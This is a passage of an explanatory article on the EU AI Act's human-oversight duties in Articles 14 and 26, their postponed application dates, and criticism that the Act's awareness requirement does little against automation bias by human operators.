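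Article 14 covers human oversight and applies only to high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their capacities and limitations, monitor them for unexpected behaviour and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

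The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 and this duty in Article 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product-safety laws. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products in the second group where other EU laws protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

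*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on providers. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review in an hour. The paper also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can't easily tell whether an employee remained aware of automation bias at a particular time.

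Awareness is also a weak goal, since the experiments on warnings found that telling people about AI mistakes did little to help them tell its good work from its bad. An operator who understands a system's capacities should also avoid rejecting its good work, but Article 14 names only over-reliance as a bias to guard against. A provider that followed the text closely might therefore produce more operators like B, who would improve oversight of the database but make oversight of the summaries worse than no oversight.
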